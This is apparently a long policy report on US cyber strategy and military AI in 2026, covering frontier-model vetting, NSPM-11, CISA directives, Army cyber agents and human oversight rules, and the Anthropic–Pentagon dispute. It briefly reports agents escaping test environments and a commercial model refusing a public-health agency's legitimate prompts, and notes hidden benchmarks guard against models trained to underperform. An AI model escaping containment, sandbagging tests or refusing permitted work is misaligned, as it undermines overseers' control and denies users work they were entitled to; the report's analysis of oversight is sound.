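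Commentators disagreed about how new the strategy was. *Trump's Cyber Strategy* (Fattahi, 2026) described a decisive shift towards offence, while *The Trump Administration's Cyber Strategy* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), written for members of Congress, found that every pillar mirrored earlier government policy. The second view fits the record of military operations better, since persistent engagement had been doctrine for eight years. The role for private companies and the reference to AI agents are newer.

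SecureWorld's *Trump Administration Issues National Cyber Strategy, Targets Cybercrime* (2026) summed up the strategy as "less compliance, more consequence". The main criticism was that the strategy did not explain how agencies would carry it out. Forrester's *White House Announces The 2026 Cyber Strategy For America* said it had only five pages of text, fewer than any other American cyber strategy of the past decade, but that earlier, more detailed guidance filled some of the gaps. Fattahi pointed to deep cuts at CISA, which has to do much of the defensive work. EDUCAUSE's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy* noted that the administration had no detailed plan for how CISA would meet its responsibilities with its limited capacity.

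### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Mythos Preview led the government to turn its general interest in AI into a specific procedure. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that the model had found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, and describes the order as a response to it and other powerful models. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) gave the same justification in its summary, noting that such models can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human input.

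The Federal Register has the full text of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order's central procedure is easiest to follow from the perspective of a developer who is finishing a new model and thinks it may be unusually good at hacking.

A developer can ask the government whether its model is a "covered frontier model". The order gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities and set the threshold at which a model is covered. They had to consult White House officials and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. The agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer could learn that its model is covered without learning what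 the threshold is.

Under the order, the director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The phrase follows a clause about setting the threshold, and Tom's Hardware reads it that way, but it could also mean the decision on each model. Either way, the NSA director, who also leads Cyber Command, has the main say in which models the government asks to see early. NSM-25 had made a civilian standards body the developers' main contact and given the NSA a specialised supporting role. By June 2026 the two had roughly swapped roles, at least for cyber capabilities.

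If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The period therefore ends when those partners get the model, possibly well before the public does. The order sets no minimum period of government access, and no interval between the partners' access and general release. It requires protections for confidentiality, cyber security and intellectual property, and against theft of the model by insiders. It also calls for requirements on how the government uses the model, without specifying them. The public text thus leaves open whether the NSA may use the 30 days only to test a model and look for flaws in American systems, or also to prepare its own operations.

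The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners together. The order does not define the term or set criteria. It states only a purpose, to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure. Anthropic was already running an early-access programme for Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, and under the order officials can help choose the partners in such programmes. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in remarks quoted by Tom's Hardware that this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Exclusion puts a bank or utility at a disadvantage, because early access would let it fix its systems before attackers have the same tool.

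Every step is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. Trump gives his reason in the opening lines, which credit American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". An early unsigned version would have made the vetting compulsory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware, so the clause also settled an argument within the administration over the drafting.

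The clause prevents officials from using this section of the order as a basis for licensing, but it does not limit their powers under other laws. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026), a CNN report, said the White House had already imposed an export control ban on Anthropic, which it later lifted, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed whether the scheme was truly voluntary among the open questions. A developer that has seen the government restrict a competitor's model may not feel free to decline a request, regardless of the order's terms.

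#### How 90 days became 30

Trump came close to signing a different version in May. The White House had already invited top AI executives when it abruptly postponed the signing event, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) reports that the text Trump signed in June was nearly identical to a draft Politico published on 22 May.

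The Washington lobbying firm BGR compared the May draft with the signed order in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences, both in the section on frontier models. The signed order reduced the government's maximum period of early access from 90 days to 30 and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

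The order gives no reason for the cut. BGR reports that some industry officials had pushed for 14 days, so 30 looks like a compromise with companies that did not want to hold back a finished product for three months. Thirty days should be enough to run a benchmark, but it leaves much less time to use the model to find flaws in government systems and then repair them, which is arguably the better use of early access.

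#### The clearinghouse

The order also directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse must coordinate the search for software flaws, find and confirm flaws itself, and set priorities for fixing them and distributing patches.

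The clearinghouse is meant to reduce duplicated work. Suppose three companies use their models to scan the same widely used login software and each finds the same flaw. The software's maintainers, who may be a few volunteers, then receive three long reports about it, and perhaps dozens of other reports that turn out to be wrong. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning beforehand, merge duplicate reports, discard false ones and tell the maintainers which flaw to fix first, but it can't require anyone to fix a flaw. The order doesn't specify whether the NSA, as a consulted agency, may keep any of the findings for its own operations.

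### NSPM-11: adoption first

Three days later, on 5 June, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which covers the government's own use of AI for military and intelligence purposes. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rests on four pillars:

- **Adoption:** agencies must find missions that AI can improve, remove unnecessary barriers and give staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay".
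- **Adaptation:** they should draw on commercial and open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customise or build their own where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance:** the systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no company or adversary may be able to switch them off or secretly change them.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible.

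Trump set deadlines of 90 or 120 days for most of the work. By 3 September 2026, the Pentagon had to revise its directive on autonomous weapons, and officials had to issue the classified annex and a new policy for governing AI in national security systems. By 3 October, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to speed up their purchasing so that their staff could use models as advanced as those the public had. The memorandum also sets terms for the companies that sell AI to these agencies.

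The NSA director shares five of the tasks, mostly with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the director of national intelligence.

| Task | NSA director's part | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for access to computing power, including high-security facilities and an AI test range | Helps the science adviser and the budget director | 3 September |
| Partnerships with willing companies to protect advanced AI, including against distillation | Works through the NSA's AI Security Center | 3 October |
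| Exchanges of data and models between agencies | Joint lead | 3 October |
| Strategy for managing AI risks, with baseline security practices | Joint lead | 3 October |
| Standard methods for testing and validating AI for national security | Acts for the Pentagon, alongside the director of national intelligence | 3 October |

These five tasks are the work of a security and standards office, and none is operational. Together with the June order, though, they give the NSA a part in testing commercial models, protecting the companies that make them and passing models between agencies. An agency with that role would know a good deal about what the models could do in an operation.

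#### What the repeal removed

NSPM-11 rescinds NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". That guidance presumably includes the companion framework and its rule treating self-spreading or self-rewriting attack software as high impact. Agencies may have kept their own versions in force until the new policy came out, since Trump told them to update their guidance after that.

NSPM-11 keeps some restraint in general form by requiring controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A program that spreads through foreign networks and loses contact with its operators would seem to fail that requirement. But the old framework also specified what officials had to do before using such a program, whom to ask and how to record an exception. The public text of NSPM-11 leaves those details to later policies.

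#### What the silence on offence can show

The public text of NSPM-11 does not mention offensive cyber operations. Apart from the National Cyber Director's title, the word "cyber" appears only in passages about training and about protecting data centres and AI systems.

Trump's adoption pillar does not exclude cyber attack. It applies to the whole "national security enterprise", which includes the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and therefore Cyber Command and the NSA. Their staff are among those who must get frontier models without delay, and the instruction to find missions that AI can improve has no exception for hacking.

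The memorandum also does not authorise any particular operation. It withdraws only NSM-25 and the guidance attached to it, so on its face it does not change NSPM-13, the classified 2018 memorandum on who may approve military cyber operations. An operator with a better AI model would therefore still need the same approval.

The annex to NSPM-11 could change either point. The memorandum describes it only as addressing "sensitive national security issues", which could mean cyber operations, nuclear command, surveillance or all of them. NSM-25's public text was more specific and said its annex covered countering adversaries' use of AI, among other things.

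#### How readers judged NSPM-11

The administration argues that earlier rules imposed "undue bureaucracy" and made agencies dependent on single suppliers while competitors moved ahead with little regard for human oversight. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a shift from "cautious governance first" to "speed of adoption first". The public text of NSPM-11 is far shorter than the memorandum it replaced and leaves most of the rules to be written later, so it is hard to accept Modern Diplomacy's description of it as the most comprehensive American statement ever on AI in war and intelligence.

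EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argued that the memorandum gives only lip service to constitutional rights and privacy. The criticism is strongest on procedure. NSPM-11 requires agencies to respect civil liberties, but NSM-25 had also required them to keep inventories of high-impact systems, bring civil liberties officials into oversight and publish the number of waivers. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* was mixed and made recommendations for Congress. A president can withdraw a memorandum, as Trump did with NSM-25, so the rules for agencies would be firmer if Congress put them in a statute.

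### What the agencies delivered

CISA acted first. On 4 June its acting director, Nick Andersen, said that a binding directive to carry out the executive order was on its way, as Daily Security Review's *CISA to Issue Binding AI Security Directive This Week* (2026) reported. The directive that followed on 10 June, BOD 26-04, covers software patching in general, though the site had expected rules about flaws in AI systems. Federal agencies must fix high-risk flaws quickly and may put off lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026).

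According to CyberScoop, a flaw gets higher priority if it affects a system exposed to the internet, if an attacker could fully automate its exploitation, if it would give the attacker control of the system, or if there is evidence that attackers are already using it. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that CISA linked the directive to AI, which increases the number of known flaws and shortens the time available to fix them. Andersen said the clear timelines and criteria would help agencies plan their resources.

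The approach is sensible if staff cannot patch everything, but it depends on sorting flaws correctly. As AI agents improve, attackers may be able to automatically exploit flaws that once required a patient expert, so a low-risk rating could become outdated before the flaw is patched. The directive also binds only civilian agencies. It does not apply directly to contractors, although *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) notes that agencies must review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems. For everyone else, including the hospitals, community banks and local utilities that CISA was meant to help under the June order, the directive is only a recommendation.

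#### Gold Eagle

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. According to Gold, a senior official told reporters that industry and government engineers would work together to "triage, prioritize and fix" flaws. In a statement carried by ABA Banking Journal's *White House announces cybersecurity clearinghouse for software patches* (2026), the White House promised to use frontier AI to keep "advancing faster than adversaries" and to cut duplicate scanning.

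The administration would not name the companies involved in Gold Eagle. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run the initiative day to day, how it would protect its data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes. Data protection matters because a central collection of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be an excellent target for a foreign intelligence service.

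CISA and the Treasury launched the software in August. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* describes it as a filter for reports before they reach VINCE, CISA's platform for coordinated disclosure. In coordinated disclosure, the finder of a flaw reports it privately so that the product's maker can fix it before the public learns of it. Gold Eagle takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Those that meet CISA's standards open a case in VINCE, where the usual process continues. CISA said it meant to add to the work that companies and researchers already do, not replace it.

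The August design for Gold Eagle is more modest than the service the White House announced in July. The experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) considered the government's promises overblown, but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. Their view fits the August design, which helps handle the large volume of reports. Even if reports are sorted faster, someone still has to write each patch, test it and persuade thousands of owners to install it.

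#### The framework nobody can read

The White House said it met the 1 August deadline for the voluntary framework for frontier models. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that officials would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The White House had still not published it as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

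The June order does not require this much secrecy. It classifies the benchmarking process, and hiding the test questions makes sense because a developer who knew them could train a model to do badly on them. But it does not classify the framework, which covers matters like how a developer applies and what protections its model receives. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell what the government may do with a model during its 30 days, or whether the NSA director has designated any model.

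Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that officials had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cites a Politico report that the vetting would cover only American developers' top products. Semafor's columnist defended the secrecy by arguing that the science of testing models is so immature that there is little to hide, and that early access gives the government a head start in offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private. These arguments are in tension, and if the second is correct, the scheme would be partly a way to acquire capabilities as well as a safety check. That is the columnist's inference, and the order gives only defensive purposes for the access.

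#### CISA and the October task force

The June order gave CISA a part in almost every cyber provision. The agency was to issue directives, help with the benchmark and the framework, and advise on the clearinghouse. On 5 October, Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the White House's newest AI security project, and that the task force had problems with expertise and outside partnerships. CISA's absence is consistent with critics' complaint in March that the administration was expanding its cyber security ambitions while weakening the civilian agency best placed to deal with hospitals, banks and utilities.

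The public can follow CISA's work fairly closely because the agency announces its directives and runs its disclosure platform in the open. Compliance with NSPM-11 is harder to check. Its 90-day and 120-day deadlines had both passed by the time of Geller's October report, but people outside the government may not know whether officials met the deadline for a classified annex or missed it by months.

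## How are US cyber forces using AI agents, and what may an agent do alone?

American military cyber forces use AI agents to search their own networks, analyse data and play the attacker in security tests. Their commanders say people check the agents' work and are responsible for every risk. There appears to be no public rule on which actions an agent may take alone, so outsiders have to rely on budget requests, testimony to Congress and officers' remarks at conferences.

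### Commercial models on top-secret networks

In May 2026 Politico reported that General Rudd had set up a joint task force of the NSA and Cyber Command to bring commercial AI models onto the most highly classified Pentagon and NSA networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks* summarises Politico's report, which relied on three unnamed people familiar with the effort. Rudd announced the task force in an internal email. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center provides most of the technical expertise.

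The task force has to work out how to run the models safely on networks with no connection to the public internet. Staff there can't send questions to a company's servers, so they need a copy of the model inside the network. According to Politico, the immediate reason for the hurry was that new models could find software flaws faster than the best human hackers. Lieutenant General Charles Moore, a former deputy commander of Cyber Command, told Politico that AI was becoming essential for detecting threats, deciding which flaws to deal with first and making faster decisions in attack and defence. None of this shows that the models have been used in an operation.

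Cyber Command also wants to avoid depending on one supplier. Brigadier General Reid Novotny, then its chief AI officer, said in Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) that the command was building systems that let operators switch freely between models, even to "an open-source made-in-China model". When he spoke in April, the NSA already had access to Claude Mythos Preview, but most other agencies did not.

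### What $138 million would buy

Cyber Command asked Congress for $5 million for "AI for Cyber Operations", its first dedicated AI programme, in fiscal year 2026, and for $138 million in fiscal year 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) gives the increase correctly, but it is from a very small base. MeriTalk reported that the command took the first $5 million from its own operations and maintenance budget to pay for trials of commercial AI and for standards for labelling data. The $138 million is less than 4 percent of the nearly $4 billion that Rudd controls, and Congress can change the request.

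According to the budget documents quoted by Breaking Defense, intelligence funding would pay for faster processing of large datasets and for tracking adversaries. Defensive funding would speed up the analysis of malware from hunt-forward missions and standardise reports. Shared funding would cover testing, the training of models and staff, and software for running agents.

The funding for offensive operations is for "target development, automated planning, and mission dependency analysis", all of which staff do before an attack. The command wants to prepare operations faster and give commanders more options. The quoted passages do not mention an agent that carries out an attack by itself, though operators could use the shared agent software for attack as well as defence.

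In testimony to senators in April, Rudd listed "exploitation" and "maneuver" among the activities his command was improving with AI, and said that many of its pilot projects were already affecting operations. He gave no examples, so his statement is fair evidence that people use AI during intrusions but weak evidence that AI agents conduct them.

The command wants to set up AI task forces throughout the organisation in 2027, modelled on the one its Cyber National Mission Force has had since 2024. It also plans to give staff access to language models at several classification levels. Planned spending then falls to $124 million in 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030. This may be because most of the cost is for setup, or because the command has not planned the later years in detail.

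It is unclear who coordinates this work. When Rear Admiral Ronzelle Green replaced Novotny in September, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) quoted an unnamed official at the command who said that everyone was "doing their own 'home brew' thing". Current and former officials could not tell where the command's central AI office was.

### Task Force Lexington

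Army Cyber Command, which supplies forces to Cyber Command, has disclosed the most about its agents. It formed Task Force Lexington in April 2026 with about eight to ten soldiers and civilians. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who leads Army Cyber Command, revealed the task force in August, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026).

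The first agents did the work of software developers, data engineers, host analysts (who examine individual machines for signs of intrusion) and exploitation analysts (who look for ways into a target's systems). Others worked in red teams, which attack their own side's networks to test them. By August the command had 17 agent-based "mission elements", or small teams, searching the Pentagon's network every day.

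Eubank had avoided commercial frontier models. He cited the price of tokens and the lack of rules for governing AI, and he wanted to show that the work did not require the largest companies. Rudd's task force took the opposite approach and was trying to bring those companies' models onto classified networks. The Army's approach costs less and makes it less dependent on the big developers, but it also leaves the Army with weaker agents if the best commercial models are much better at finding intruders.

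The Army trains its agents much as it trains people. Each agent has a work role that a human also holds and must meet the same standard. It practises in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes cannot reach a real network. Human operators check its work and retrain it if necessary before letting it work on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. By October the task force had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). A Cyber Protection Team is a unit that helps local staff defend a network. Mapping out the roles does not prove that the whole team works, although Eubank said that none of his agents had "strayed" so far.

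Eubank also described how he intends to give the agents more freedom. His staff write down the limits that human operators have learned from experience, apply them to the agents, and then "incrementally reduce the guardrails over time". *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may start doing a task without supervision. The board's criteria are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how many clean runs an agent needs, or whether dangerous tasks require more than routine ones.

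Eubank said the agents' work covers missions to "operate and secure the network, defend the network, or attack the network" (MeriTalk, 2026), which shows that the command has not limited agents to defence. His public examples are mostly defensive, however. Red teams do attack networks, but with the owner's agreement, and exploitation analysts may help plan an intrusion without carrying it out.

#### What "in the loop" means in practice

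Eubank said in October that all of the agents' work had "a human in the loop". Strictly, this means that a person must check or approve an agent's action before it takes effect. But Eubank also said that each team of agents checks in daily with its human team, which then reviews the agents' work. An agent can take thousands of steps between check-ins.

Checking an agent's work is harder if agents are as fast as Eubank claimed. He said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. He did not describe the work or compare the number of mistakes, so the figure is weak evidence of what agents can do in general. At that speed, an agent would produce about three months of an officer's work each day, too much for a colleague to check line by line in a daily meeting. The checker would have to rely on samples, summaries or other software.

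The two statements may be compatible if agents that only read data report once a day and agents that change something on the network wait for approval each time. Eubank has not publicly said that the command divides agents this way. In August he described a more general test, in which staff ask every day whether a human or an agent should be responsible for a given risk. He said they had always chosen a human so far.

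### Project Griffin

The Army's next project, Project Griffin, is a pilot to build AI agents that respond to intrusions as well as report them. The system, which the Army calls the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node, would decide on defensive actions and carry them out on the Army's network. SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* lists changing firewall settings and patching flaws among the possible actions.

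Companies had until 27 August to respond, and 108 did. The Army narrowed these to ten and in October chose two, Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology, an American technology services firm. ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot* puts the combined value of the awards at $2.6 million, which is enough for an experiment but not for defending an army's networks.

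Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said the first awards were for the part of the system that takes action. He wanted it to respond autonomously within limits set by a human operator, or together with the operator, which he said the Army had not done before. Which actions the agents may take is still open. Eubank expected the hardest question to be whether humans were "ready to let the agent actually take action", according to The Vanguard USA.

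### One decision under three rules

Suppose that at two in the morning an agent detects a computer in an Army supply office trying the same administrator's password on one machine after another. The cause could be an intruder, or a forgotten program that an administrator set to run overnight. The agent can isolate the computer by changing the network so that it can communicate only with the security team.

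Suppose that an intruder, if there is one, takes over another machine every five minutes. The one analyst on duty needs 20 minutes to reach the alert, and the rest of the security team arrives at eight. The Army could require the agent to ask first, require it to announce the isolation and give the analyst two minutes to veto it, or let it act at once and leave a record for the team to review at eight.

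| Rule | If there is an intruder | If it is a false alarm | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval first | He takes about four more machines before the analyst agrees | The analyst refuses and the office keeps its computer | The analyst |
| Two-minute veto | He takes no more machines | The office loses its computer for about 18 minutes, until the analyst restores it | The analyst who did not object, or the commander who chose two minutes |
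| Review afterwards | He takes no more machines | The office has no computer until the team reviews the record at eight | The commander who allowed the agent to act |

The veto in this example is of little use because the analyst cannot reach the alert in time. Extending the window to 20 minutes would give the analyst time to use the veto, but would give the intruder as much time as the approval rule does. The two rules would still differ if the analyst never answered, because the agent would isolate the computer under the veto rule but do nothing under the approval rule, and the intruder would have taken over about 70 machines by eight o'clock.

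The approval rule seems to make accountability clearest when requests are few, because one person approved each action. An analyst approving 200 isolations in a shift will probably start agreeing by habit, and will then take the blame for decisions that the agent in effect made. Reviewing actions afterwards makes the commander who set the limits responsible, which is arguably more honest, but it only works if the record shows what information the agent had and why it acted. The Army asked Griffin's bidders for an automatic audit trail, a master kill switch and an undo function.

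The choice also depends on how often the alarms are false. Pugh said that the Army's AI monitoring platform, Panoptic Junction, detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90 percent. That figure does not show how often the platform flags innocent activity. If a network has 100,000 events a day and ten are malicious, a system that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one innocent event in a thousand would produce about 109 alerts a day. Only nine of those alerts, or about 8 percent, would be real.

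Let p be the chance that an alert is real, L the damage from waiting when it is, and C the harm from isolating an innocent machine. If a human with enough time would always judge correctly, the agent should act without waiting when:

p × L > (1 − p) × C

If p is 8 percent, waiting is still slightly better when delay does nine times as much harm as a needless isolation, but the agent should act when delay does twenty times as much. An office laptop therefore needs different rules from a server that controls access to the whole network, and the same server may need different rules in peacetime and in a crisis. The undo function helps by reducing C. Army Cyber Command's practice of having a board decide task by task fits this reasoning better than one rule for all agents, provided the board has figures for false alarms as well as successes.

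### Machine speed and machine error

The case for letting agents act alone starts with the speed and scale of automated attacks. Pugh asked what the Army could do against thousands of simultaneous autonomous attacks, and his answer was a system that does not immediately need a human at a keyboard. Cyber Command also argues in its budget documents that it must respond faster than "human operators alone can achieve". If attackers use agents while defenders wait for approval, each wait gives the attackers more time. Pugh added that criminals and hostile states will use the technology whatever rules Washington sets for itself.

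This argument is strong for actions like isolation, which take place on the Army's own network and can be reversed. In AI Security Institute tests, models have already got through a whole simulated company network without human help, though nobody was defending it. The argument is weaker for attacks on other networks, because the Army cannot undo what it does to a foreign server, and a force that chooses when to attack usually has time to ask for permission.

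One argument against letting agents act alone is that their errors spread as fast as their successes. A tired analyst may wrongly isolate one machine, but 17 teams of agents with the same training and the same blind spot can make that mistake across a network before anyone has read the first alert. An intruder who learns which behaviour triggers isolation could also imitate it on hundreds of machines, causing the defenders' agents to shut down their own network. Pugh described Army plans for a similar trick, which would lure attackers' agents towards decoys where they would waste their tokens.

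There is little public evidence on how often any of this would happen. Eubank's statement that no agent has strayed covers about six months under close supervision, so it is weak evidence about agents working alone. Army officials seem to take the reply seriously, because their requirements for Griffin include a kill switch and an undo function, which are only useful if agents make mistakes. They also asked for agents that do not create new openings for attackers. The companies responded to these requirements in the same summer that AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had escaped from test environments.

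Somebody has to notice an agent's mistake before pressing the kill switch, so correcting the mistake involves the human delay that the Army wants to remove from the response. Griffin could reduce the damage by limiting how many machines an agent may isolate in an hour, which would slow down a mistaken agent without delaying its first few actions. But the limit would also help an attacker who spreads to new machines faster than the agent may isolate them.

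### The gap in directive 3000.09

The Pentagon has a detailed policy for weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, but it does not cover cyber agents. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as directive 3000.09, excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities".

The weapons the directive covers must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon that passes the required reviews may attack without a person approving each attack, so the directive does not require a human in the loop. Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. If it cannot keep to the time, area and other limits its commander intended, it must stop or ask an operator. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before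 development begins and again before forces receive them.

One exemption from the senior reviews closely resembles the Army's problem. It lets commanders defend a base with an operator-supervised system that picks its own targets if the targets are objects, not people, and the attack is too fast or too large for humans to handle. An agent that isolates machines during a mass intrusion is roughly equivalent. The Pentagon has publicly stated when speed justifies autonomy in missile defence, but apparently not in cyber defence.

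Cyber agents are still subject to other rules despite the exclusion. Military cyber operations need authorisation and legal review. The Pentagon's 2020 AI principles, which the directive reproduces, are worded to cover all of the department's AI and call for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Novotny said that existing military rules, not new ones for AI, protect civilian targets. He told Axios that if the command trained a model to "go hack an entire country", the command would know about the hospitals and schools beforehand and would test that the model followed instructions. He also ruled out ever releasing a "human-out-of-the-loop tool", but he made that promise in an interview and has since left the post.

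In NSPM-11, the White House ordered a revision of the directive by 3 September and a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) notes that this is the directive's first fixed schedule for revision. In late July, *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing what the update should contain. No revised text appears to have been made public by late October, so there is no sign that the cyberspace exclusion has changed.

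The Pentagon may have finished the revision without announcing it. In April it approved a new targeting doctrine without public notice, and Bloomberg later reported the contents in a story that NDTV carried as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine covers what US forces fire at in combat, and it predicts a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says that the speed of future war may require complete autonomy, and that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", but did not say which decisions are critical.

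NSPM-11 calls for an update to the directive that respects the chain of command and keeps up with AI's capabilities, but it does not require the Pentagon to bring cyber agents under the directive. The Pentagon could make the update without changing the list of exclusions. CSIS argues that software linking sensors, decisions and weapons should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. That would extend the directive to such software, but an agent like Griffin's might still fall outside it, because the directive also excludes systems that are not weapons.

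The Pentagon does have a written rule on human approval for one kind of AI work. Under an instruction in force since 8 September, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to software functions that are critical to security or safety, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports. The rule could apply to a Griffin agent that writes its own fix for a flaw. But it is a rule for software developers and hardly fits an agent that isolates a computer.

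## Who decides what a privately built model may be used for?

The most capable models that US cyber forces can put inside their agents belong to private companies, which set their own usage rules. Older cyber tools seldom came with such rules. An agency that wrote an exploit, or bought one outright, could use it wherever the agency's own rules allowed. But the developer of a frontier model writes terms of use, trains the model to refuse some requests and decides whether to supply the next version. In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over which of them sets the limits. Two federal courts have since reached different results on what the government may do to a supplier that refuses the government's terms.

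### What a developer controls after delivery

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon has used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic limits what customers do with Claude through training, automated monitoring and a usage policy, but it has much less control on a government network than on its commercial service.

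| Means of control | Commercial service | Claude Gov on a government network |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model refuses some requests | The model behaves as trained until a new version replaces it |
| Monitoring | Software detects harmful use as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Software records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them and the software cannot intervene |
| Usage policy | Users accept a standard list of prohibited uses | The contract has fewer prohibitions, and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing them |
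| Withdrawal | The company can close an account | The company cannot shut down a delivered model but can decline to supply a new one |

Suppose a military operator asks Claude Gov to write an exploit for a foreign router. If the model was trained to refuse such requests, it will refuse on a classified network too. Anthropic cannot see requests made there, so if the model complies, the company would learn of a breach of contract only if somebody reported it. Anthropic can therefore influence how the model is used mainly through how it trained the model and what it agrees to supply next.

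An agency can also get refusals because it bought the wrong version of a model. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The government later cited the episode in court as a reason to distrust the company.

### The demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

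Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the two exceptions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He objected to surveillance mainly because existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. He also feared that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended.

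In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The memo also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until five o'clock on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

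Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

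In his memo, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also claimed the company wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later said the claim referred to a December meeting where Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call for permission if it ever needed an exception to one of the limits.

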